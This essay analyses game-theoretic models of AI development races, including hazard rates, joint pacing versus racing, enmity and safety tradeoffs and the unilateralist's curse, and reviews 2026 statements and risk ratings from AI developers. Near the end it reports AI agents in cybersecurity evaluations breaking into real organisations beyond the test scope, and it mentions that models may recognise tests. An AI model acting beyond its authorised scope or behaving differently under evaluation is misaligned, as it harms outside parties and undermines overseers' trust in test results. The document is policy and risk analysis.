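Developers usually state the chance of catastrophe over a period or without any period, while this condition needs a yearly rate. If the hazard is constant and the chance of catastrophe within T years is q, the hazard is:

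λ = −ln(1 − q) / T

A 25 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 2.9 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance is about 1.05 percent. A developer that estimates 25 percent therefore prefers joint pacing only if pacing lowers its annual profit growth by less than 2.9 percentage points. At 10 percent, the limit is 1.05 points.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at around 10 percent, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. His figure is an overall forecast, so his estimate for an all-out race could be higher.

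The table gives the break-even chance of disaster over ten years. The growth rates and safety speeds are illustrations, not calibrations.

| Profit growth if both race | Safety speed 0.2 | Safety speed 0.5 | Safety speed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| 10% a year | 55% | 39% | 18% |
| 20% a year | 80% | 63% | 33% |

With growth of 10 percent and a safety speed of 0.5, the break-even risk is 39 percent, so a developer with any estimate from 10 to 25 percent prefers to race. With growth of 5 percent, the break-even risk falls to 22 percent, and a developer with an estimate of 25 percent prefers to pace. Faster safety work makes pacing more attractive because the developer gives up less growth.

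A young industry may grow much faster than 20 percent a year for a while, which would raise the break-even risk. But the growth that matters is α − β, what is left over when both firms race. Two firms that mostly take customers from each other may each have a strong incentive to move ahead but gain little from racing together. The condition also assumes that development is free, so it overstates the profit that pacing gives up if racing costs more than pacing. GZERO Media notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending huge amounts of cash, much of it borrowed, on data centres, and suggests that a slower pace would suit them while financing and construction are bottlenecks.

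The period that a developer's estimate covers matters as much as the probability. A 25 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is a hazard of 5.8 percent a year, while the same chance spread over 20 years is a hazard of 1.4 percent a year. With profit growth of 10 percent and a safety speed of 0.5, a developer prefers pacing at the higher hazard and racing at the lower one.

The formula also assumes that the danger lasts as long as the race does, while many people expect it to be concentrated in one transition. Suppose the danger disappears after ten years. If firms that paced can then go at full speed too, the break-even risk is unchanged, because at that risk racing and pacing still give equal expected profits in every year. But if they must stay at half speed forever while the survivors of a race grow safely, the break-even risk in the 5 percent case rises from 22 to about 41 percent,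 at a discount rate of 10 percent. For a profit-maximising firm that expects a short transition, the case for pacing therefore depends on when the pacing ends.

### Patience matters when the danger grows

If the hazard is constant, a race is as dangerous in its first year as in its thirtieth. But the frontier keeps moving away from the threshold during a race, so the hazard could well rise. If it does, racing has higher expected profits than restraint at first and lower ones later, and the firms' patience determines which period counts for more.

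Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, with a 10 percent chance of disaster in the first ten years. The hazard in the tenth year is 2.1 percent a year, and the chance of disaster within 30 years is 61 percent, compared with 27 percent if the hazard had been constant. If profits grow at 5 percent in a race and safety advances at speed 0.5, expected profits are higher under joint racing than under joint pacing for about 24 years and lower afterwards. The break-even effective hazard is 2.5 percent. A firm that discounts at 8 percent a year faces an effective hazard of 2.8 percent and prefers joint pacing, while one that discounts at 12 percent faces 2.0 percent and prefers joint racing. Both would have preferred joint racing if the hazard had been constant with the same ten-year chance of disaster.

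Fudenberg and Koh prove this more generally. Greater patience, a higher hazard and faster safety progress all weakly favour pacing. Patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant above the threshold, and always favours pacing if the hazard rises there.

The example keeps the discount rate fixed as the danger changes. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that a higher existential risk makes individuals more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it. If the managers of AI companies reacted this way, a rising danger would affect their preference between restraint and racing less than the example suggests.

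### Why racing can remain stable

In the models where developers choose only once, a developer that preferred joint restraint could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, so if one starts racing, the other can follow immediately and the first gains no lead. Racing against a pacing rival is therefore worth no more than joint racing, and a firm that prefers joint pacing has no reason to break it. The preference condition and the assurance condition are then the same.

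Under their Proposition 3, two firms that start on the threshold and adopt a grim trigger, the strategy from the RAND study's repeated game, both keep pacing if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, not just the exponential one, but each firm must have this preference at every capability level it will reach. A firm that prefers pacing today but expects to prefer racing in five years can't sustain permanent pacing.

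The grim trigger's threat is credible only if each firm would want to race once the other has started, which requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens slows to the speed of safety for a short while, it gives up own-profit growth of (1 − g)α a year and avoids a yearly hazard of λ until the rival draws level. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. A firm that isn't ahead can't lower the danger, because its rival sets the frontier.

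There are therefore three ranges for the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | Is joint pacing stable? | Is joint racing stable? | Example: chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | no | yes | below 22% |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | yes | yes | 22% to 39% |
| Above (1 − g)α | yes | no | above 39% |

The example uses a constant hazard, α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and g = 0.5, so profits grow by 5 percent a year in a joint race. With these numbers, a developer whose estimate is 10 percent is in a deadlock, and one whose estimate is 25 percent is in an assurance game.

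In the lowest range, no agreement can make permanent pacing stable. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so however its rival responds, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. It can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, and it will not accept permanent pacing, which is worth less to it in this range.

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead starts on the threshold. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then pace, everyone is safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. Both firms can therefore end up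 racing even though they know they would both be better off pacing.

The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so the range exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm. Without that harm, a firm would give up the same growth by pacing alone as by pacing together, and the two cutoffs would be equal.

The choice also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the two are level but already past the threshold. Before they can pace, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, while their profits don't grow and the danger continues. In the example with a 25 percent estimate and a 10 percent discount rate, they would accept a joint pause of up to about 11 months. If it had to be longer, both would rather keep racing. With a 30 percent estimate, they would accept up to about 2.4 years. A company can therefore prefer pacing as a general policy but reject it today because it thinks the industry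 is already too far past the threshold.

Even where pacing is stable, it may not be the most profitable option. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and r + λ is below α, Fudenberg and Koh find a stable arrangement in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Two companies that care only about profit might therefore agree to limit their race but not to make it safe.

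### Internal models that rivals can't see

Continuous observation is a strong assumption, since companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The firm's rival sees the capability only once it is deployed, and profits and danger also begin only then.

A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead. The rival starts racing once the lead appears, but it never catches up because both firms then move at top speed. This makes racing alone worth more than joint racing, and the prisoner's dilemma returns for firms with a weak preference for pacing.

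With α = 0.10, β = 0.05, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, firms that put the ten-year risk at 23 percent can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 7 months. The limit rises to about 2.1 years at 25 percent and about 7 years at 30 percent. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because each would rather stay on the threshold than race even if its rival would keep pacing either way. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to firms that barely prefer pacing, and transparency cannot help firms that prefer to race.

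These figures are again illustrations, and assuming that the lead is permanent probably favours a cheater too much. Rivals in real industries copy one another, hire one another's staff and sometimes overtake the leader. If leads fade, firms could tolerate longer lags.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that tracks a company's internal research, could shorten the lag. A shorter lag makes pacing possible under more conditions but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing remains a stable outcome whatever the lag if each firm expects the other to race.

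### How the number of firms changes the incentive

Safety improves on its own in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies must spend resources on it that could have gone to speed. When the same industry-wide resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

A simplified calculation shows why there can be too many firms for a race to be worth running. Suppose that N equal firms race, the winner takes a prize W, the others get nothing, and catastrophe costs each firm as much as the prize is worth. If the chance of catastrophe is q, each firm expects:

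(1 − q)W/N − qW

The race has a negative expected value when N is larger than (1 − q)/q. At an estimate of 25 percent, that means more than three firms, and at 10 percent, more than nine. In the paper's own model, the threshold depends on how much each firm spends on safety, which can vary there but is fixed here. Splitting resources among more firms also raises the danger in that model, so additional firms both shrink each firm's expected prize and make the race riskier.

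Firms keep racing above the critical market size because staying out doesn't protect them from a catastrophe, as in the comparison of P with S. In the simplified case, a firm that leaves the race expects −qW, while one that stays also has a chance of the prize.

Above the critical size, firms that care only about profit satisfy the preference condition for a halt, because they would all be better off if nobody built AGI, even though each keeps building it. They therefore have a purely commercial reason to support rules that bind the whole industry. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three economists work. He says firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

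A firm can also slow its competitors by going first. If it convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. If they doubt the promise, the firm would lose speed and gain nothing. The article also describes two less obvious policies. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make AGI safer because they spend some of the money on safety. A public project that puts safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

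Mattias Polborn, the third economist, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Beyond some unknown level of looseness, the technology destroys everybody, so the risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win the prize.

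Players prefer joint restraint at any estimate of the risk, because equal restrictions give them equal chances of winning no matter how strict the restrictions are. But each can gain by loosening its restrictions slightly more than the others do, and the gain depends on the decisiveness of the contest. A player whose restrictions are 10 percent looser than its single rival's has a 57 percent chance of winning if the decisiveness is 3 and a 95 percent chance if it is 30.

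Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness and catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. These are the chances of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome:

| Number of players | Decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

More players make the technology safer here, because a small lead is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for the player who takes that lead. In the later paper, more players make the technology less safe, because extra competitors lead players to shift a fixed pool of resources away from safety. Which result is closer to reality depends on whether companies cut safety mostly to save money and staff or to make their systems more powerful.

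Polborn's result that two players are the worst case also requires that the prize be worth no more than survival. He defends this by noting that almost nobody would accept an even chance of a prize or death. That is true of people, but for a start-up with small current profits, the prize may be worth many times everything it could lose. If the prize is worth ten times as much as survival, his formula makes four players the worst case.

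### If owners, staff and founders count their own lives

If a disaster would kill a company's owners, staff and founders, some of them may care more about that than about their shares. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out, but note that firms that took any wider losses into account could sustain pacing more easily, and that there would be fewer conditions under which they always race.

In the earlier example, profits grow by 5 percent, the safety speed is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. A person who counts only profits prefers joint racing at any ten-year estimate of catastrophe below 22 percent. If they also place a constant yearly value on being alive, then at an estimate of 20 percent they switch to joint pacing once that value exceeds about 0.3 times their current yearly share of the profits. At 15 percent, the value has to be about 1.3 times that share, and at 10 percent about 3.3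 times.

People within one company may therefore have different preferences about pacing. An employee who receives $50,000 a year of the profits and estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would prefer pacing if they value a year of life at more than about $170,000, which is below the $250,000 that Jones used. A founder who receives $100 million a year would need to value a year of life at more than $330 million. The founder may well value it that highly, because extra money matters less to someone who is already rich. The calculation leaves out this effect by counting every dollar equally, but it made rich people more cautious in Jones's model.

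It also applies the value people place on very small risks of death to a 20 percent risk. Polborn explains that valuing a life at $10 million means people accept small extra risks for higher pay, not that they would die for that sum. People usually ask for much more per unit of risk when the risk is large, which again favours pacing. But an owner who expects safe AI to lengthen their life would give the danger somewhat less weight, since pacing also delays that benefit.

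Polborn takes an extreme case from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending mankind. Someone with that view would not accept any such risk in order to win. Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, which is far below anything discussed for AI.

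In Polborn's model, caring about one's own survival reduces the danger by making the prize smaller relative to the loss. With two players and a decisiveness of 30, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent if catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and about 7 percent if it is a hundred times as bad. But the chance falls only if both players see catastrophe as that much worse. The stable level of danger depends only on the player that values winning most, and the others match its recklessness because being more careful would make them lose the prize without making anyone safer. If one player thinks catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as winning is good and the other thinks it is only ten times as bad, the chance of catastrophe is still 42 percent.

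## Trust in one's own safety work

Someone who fears for their own life may still want to race if they expect their own AI to be much safer than a rival's. The thresholds for a permanent halt assumed that the danger is the same whoever wins. A developer that trusts its own staff and methods more than its rival's will reject that assumption, which can change the game it is playing. Restraint again means a permanent halt, with a payoff of 0.

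### When the danger depends on the winner

Suppose a developer values winning at 10, a rival's safe victory at 2 and catastrophe at −40. It puts the risk of catastrophe from its own AI at 5 percent and from its rival's at 40 percent. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, the developer's estimate of the risk in a joint race is the average of those two figures, weighted by each side's chance of winning.

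Racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 to the developer. Leaving the race to the rival is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 40 = −14.8. A joint race is worth 7.5 if the developer wins and −14.8 if it loses, so its expected value, P, depends heavily on the developer's odds of winning.

| Chance of winning | q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 7.5 | 0 | −10.3 | −14.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
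| 50% | 22.5% | 7.5 | 0 | −3.7 | −14.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 80% | 12% | 7.5 | 0 | 3.0 | −14.8 | Deadlock |

The developer prefers racing to a halt once its chance of winning is above about 66 percent. Suppose it has one rival, and each trusts itself and distrusts the other to the same degree. If they agree on the odds, at least one of them has a chance of 50 percent or less and prefers a halt. If each instead believes it has, say, an 80 percent chance, both reject a halt, and at least one is wrong about its position. Better information about who is ahead would persuade one of them to prefer a halt, or both if the race turned out to be close.

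The two developers can't both be right about safety either. If each AI in fact carries a 22.5 percent risk of catastrophe, the danger of a joint race at even odds is the same as before, but racing alone is worth −1.25. The developers are then in an assurance game. They face a prisoner's dilemma only because each believes most of the danger comes from the other's AI.

The assurance condition depends only on the developer's own risk, and with these values it holds when that risk is at least 20 percent. We can't tell from an overall estimate of 22.5 percent whether a developer would keep to a treaty, because that estimate could combine two equal risks or one very small risk and one very large one.

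A developer that trusts its own safety work has another reason to join a race, because joining makes it less likely that the more dangerous AI wins. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the comparison between P and S, whereas it cancelled out when the danger was the same whoever won. At even odds, with catastrophe worth −40, joining is worth 11.2 more than staying out. It would still be worth 8.8 more if the developer valued a rival's safe victory as highly as its own. If catastrophe were worth −80, the advantage would rise from 11.2 to 18.2, so the worse this developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to join.

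### How competition lowers safety

The 5 percent may not hold in a race, because precautions take time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this tradeoff between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.75 therefore runs a 25 percent risk of disaster.

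How much risk a team will take to win depends on its enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be for it relative to disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Compared with winning, the developer in the example loses 8 if its rival wins safely and 50 in a catastrophe, so its enmity is 8/50, or 0.16.

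Suppose two such teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.12. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, the laggard can win only by dropping to just under 0.63. Its expected payoff would be 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 40, or −8.5. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 40, which is also −8.5, so it has no reason to cut safety that far. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by undercutting it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

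If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives these average risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Value of a rival's win | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2 | 15% | 32% |
| 0.4 | −10 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 | −40 | 67% | 83% |

All of this danger comes from competition, since a team without rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety. With two teams and an enmity of 0.16, racing alone is worth the full 10 and racing together about −1. Both teams would prefer a mutual halt to a joint race, yet each would be eager to break the halt because it could race carefully without a competitor.

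A developer that expects to be both much safer than its rival and likely to win must also believe that it has a large lead in capability. Under this scoring rule, a team with a safety level of 0.95, or a 5 percent risk, beats a rival with a level of 0.6 only if it is ahead by more than 0.35 in capability. If capabilities are random, the careful team wins about 21 percent of the time, and a joint race is worth about −10 to it.

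The same pressure can move a favourite from deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose competition raises the developer's own risk from 5 to 15 percent and its rival's from 40 to 50 percent. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the developer now faces an overall risk of 22 percent, and the value of a joint race falls from 3.0 to −1.8. It would prefer a mutual halt to a joint race, but it would still rather race alone, which it values at 7.5.

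That 7.5 may be too optimistic. A developer that breaks a treaty may have to work in secret and finish before its rivals notice, which leaves little time for careful testing. If the rush raised its own risk to 20 percent or more, it would gain nothing by cheating. Quick detection might therefore both shorten a cheater's head start and make a careful solo race less plausible.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question two assumptions behind Armstrong and colleagues' results. The first is that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck also matters, cutting corners helps a team less, and the race is usually less dangerous. The second is that only the winner's AI can do harm. If the losers' systems can also do harm, the danger grows, because losers tend to cut more corners and each team can rely on the others' precautions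 instead of taking its own.

These assumptions also affect the value of openness about capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 0.16, this ignorance removes the risk entirely. Emery and colleagues compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's. Openness can reveal a close race, which makes both teams reckless, or a wide gap, which lets them take fewer risks. They find openness more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

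Lowering enmity makes the race safer in both papers. Bova and colleagues suggest doing this with a windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of its prize to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every team values the donated half midway between its own victory and a rival's. Effective enmity then falls from 0.16 to about 0.08, and the average risk with two teams falls from 15 to 8 percent. Models with a fixed risk leave out this reduction in danger.

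### Safer technology and riskier deployment

Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from a developer that uses it, but it also makes racing more attractive. If the developer in the example cuts its own risk from 22 to 18 percent, the value of racing alone rises from −1 to 1, so it would break a halt that it would have kept before the improvement.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model of two states, where restraint means waiting to deploy a technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In each period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

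In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version, which has a 5 percent risk. If the most powerful version's risk is below about 17 percent, both states immediately deploy the best version they have.

If researchers cut that risk from 21 to 16 percent, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent with the paper's other parameters. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when each risky act becomes safer. Further safety work lowers the overall chance from there, but even cutting the risk to 5 percent would leave the overall chance at about 5 percent, above the original 4 percent. These figures are for the safest stable outcome, so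 a race in which the states fail to coordinate could be worse.

The more hostile rival states are, the more danger they accept when deploying their most powerful versions of the technology. Safety advances are then more likely to help, because the states have less caution left to give up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made the technology much safer. This advice fits moderate rivals better than bitter ones, who may already be deploying whatever they have.

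When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands, though it could get the same performance more safely if it caught up. The leader may respond by deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. From the leader's point of view, this haste is a safety measure, like joining a race against a less careful developer.

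### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer may be wrong to trust its own safety work, and the developers most likely to race are also the most likely to have made this mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough. This becomes more likely as the number of people grows, even if nobody is selfish and their errors are unbiased.

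In the example, the developer would race alone if it estimated its own risk at below 20 percent. Suppose the true risk is 30 percent for every developer, and each developer's estimate has a typical error of 10 percentage points. Each then has about a 16 percent chance of estimating its risk at below 20 percent. The chance that at least one does so is 29 percent with two developers, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten, so a race might start even if most developers correctly hold back.

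The same problem affects treaties that need everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one member of a group can also spoil a joint project, as when a single state vetoes a United Nations resolution. If a halt requires every developer to sign, the developer with the lowest estimate of the danger can block it.

Real developers share research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably less independent than the model assumes. This weakens the curse, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Developers may also lean towards optimism as a group. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Someone who thought advanced AI was far too dangerous to build would be unlikely to found a company to build it.

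One remedy is for each agent to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one example, where the typical error is 1, two agents should each act only if their estimate of the value is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Another remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let a vote or an institution decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following year.

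Both remedies require similar restraint from other developers. A developer that doubts its own optimism should be less willing to break a halt, but if its rival is already racing, self-doubt only weakens its belief that it is the safer of the two.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, objects that the historical record doesn't support their argument. They had already conceded much of this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with him. But they also suspect that we remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, such as the farmer who released rabbits in Australia. The historical argument is also weaker for AI, because humanity survived all its past mistakes and could learn from them, which would be impossible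 after extinction.

### The record of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rated as "very low but not negligible" the risk that its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi quotes a later Anthropic rating that was still very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence of safety, since the true risk can keep rising until one occurs. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of very low for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.

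That month, news also emerged that AI agents had reached real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations because of misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

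In August, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low in September.

These incidents were far from catastrophes, but they are relevant to how much a developer should trust itself. Similar failures happened at two leading companies, so either would need a good reason to think its rival eight times as dangerous as itself. The incidents don't prove that the two are equally safe, because the number of failures a company reports also depends on how many tests it runs and how open it is.

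A developer can calculate how far such an incident should shift its estimate. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that its safety work is good, in which case its own risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. Otherwise its work is as poor as it believes its rival's to be, and its risk is 40 percent. Its average estimate is 12 percent, and racing alone is worth 4. If an incident then occurs that is three times as likely with poor safety work as with good, the developer should be only 57 percent sure that its work is good. Its estimate rises to 20 percent, and racing alone is worth exactly as much as a halt. If the incident were only twice as likely with poor safety work, the estimate would rise to about 17 percent, and racing alone would still be worth more than a halt.

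Anthropic's ratings can't replace the 5 percent in the example because they aren't probabilities, and because they cover the dangers of existing models, while q includes the dangers of systems that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which explains the new rating, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either would make good results on today's models a poor guide to the outcome of a race.

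The ratings are also the company's judgement of its own work. In October, METR, an outside evaluator, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say that their fairly brief review relied solely on Anthropic's report, and that Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. With only the report to go on, they could test the company's reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

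## What developers' words and conduct show

What the heads of AI companies say about the danger, and what their companies do about it, is evidence of what they expect from a race and whether they would rather everyone held back. Anthropic's ratings of its existing models are much weaker evidence of its leaders' views on these questions. Some company heads have put a number on the chance of disaster, and in 2026 several said they wanted to slow down if others would too. But "slowing down" can mean anything from a two-week wait to a permanent ban, and supporting a two-week wait takes far less conviction than supporting a ban.

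### The published estimates

In September 2025, Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He probably meant these as round figures, since they add up to 100 percent and leave no room for outcomes in between.

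Amodei's 25 percent isn't q. VandeHei asked about the end of humanity, but Amodei answered about a vaguer event he didn't define. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. Mass unemployment would be far less bad than the catastrophe in the formulas. His 25 percent is also an overall forecast, which covers both futures where developers race and futures where they hold back.

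These two differences have opposite effects. Suppose half of his bad outcomes are catastrophes, making the overall risk of catastrophe 12.5 percent, and he sees an even chance that developers will slow down enough to cut the risk to 5 percent. The risk in a race is then 20 percent. It would be 35 percent if four-fifths of the bad outcomes were catastrophes, and about 12 percent if only a third were.

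Other leaders have been less precise. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put his p(doom) as high as 20 percent, but doesn't report the question he was answering. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the danger in January 2026 without giving a number, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did the same in a post that November.

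Evan Hubinger's estimate is easier to use because he named both an event and a period. Estimates of 10 percent or more are not unusual among researchers, judging by the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite. Nate Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent.

In July 2025 Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who feels this way gets that benefit from any launch, whoever makes it and however it ends, but not from a permanent halt. In the example where a win is worth 10, a rival's win 2 and catastrophe −40, a joint race at a 20 percent risk is worth −3.2 and a halt is worth 0. A developer who valued seeing superintelligence at more than 3.2 would prefer the race.

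### A danger that depends on choices

Amodei has since objected to the idea of a fixed probability of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he criticises people who imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks could be "very small".

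This fits the formulas well, since it claims that q′, the danger after a careful delay, is much lower than q, the danger of a race. Hassabis and Amodei both said something similar at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the Forum's transcript, Hassabis calls safety a very tractable problem if researchers have enough time, but a much harder one if separate projects race each other. Amodei sees a risk of something going wrong if "we're all racing" without guardrails.

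A developer that believes a few years of work could cut the danger to 2 percent has a strong reason to want a joint delay. It also has a reason to reject a permanent halt, which would give up the benefits of nearly safe AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that good practice can make AI safe but hardly argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, the case for a short delay weakens and the case for a long delay or a halt gets stronger.

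### What they say about slowing down together

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that the upside of AGI was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. A few months later, the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. Together, these positions are consistent with preferring a race to a permanent halt and a slower race to a faster one.

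At Davos, Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would need coordination. He expected AGI in five to ten years, whereas Amodei thought it might take only one or two. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to it. When the moderator replied that he could, Amodei said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work it out.

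In another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. This is unusually direct evidence on whether he prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, because the question assumed that no rival would race ahead. But he didn't say how long the pause should last, and his wish for a slightly slower pace suggests he had a delay in mind.

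Transformer concludes that the executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would like to slow down but none will do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same label. But companies in an assurance game would also refuse to slow down alone if they didn't trust each other. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether a company would break a pause that all its rivals were keeping. Amodei's confidence about Hassabis hints that he sees an assurance game between their companies, but his worry about enforcement suggests that he doesn't expect one with China.

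### Asking for the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for American help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The full text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

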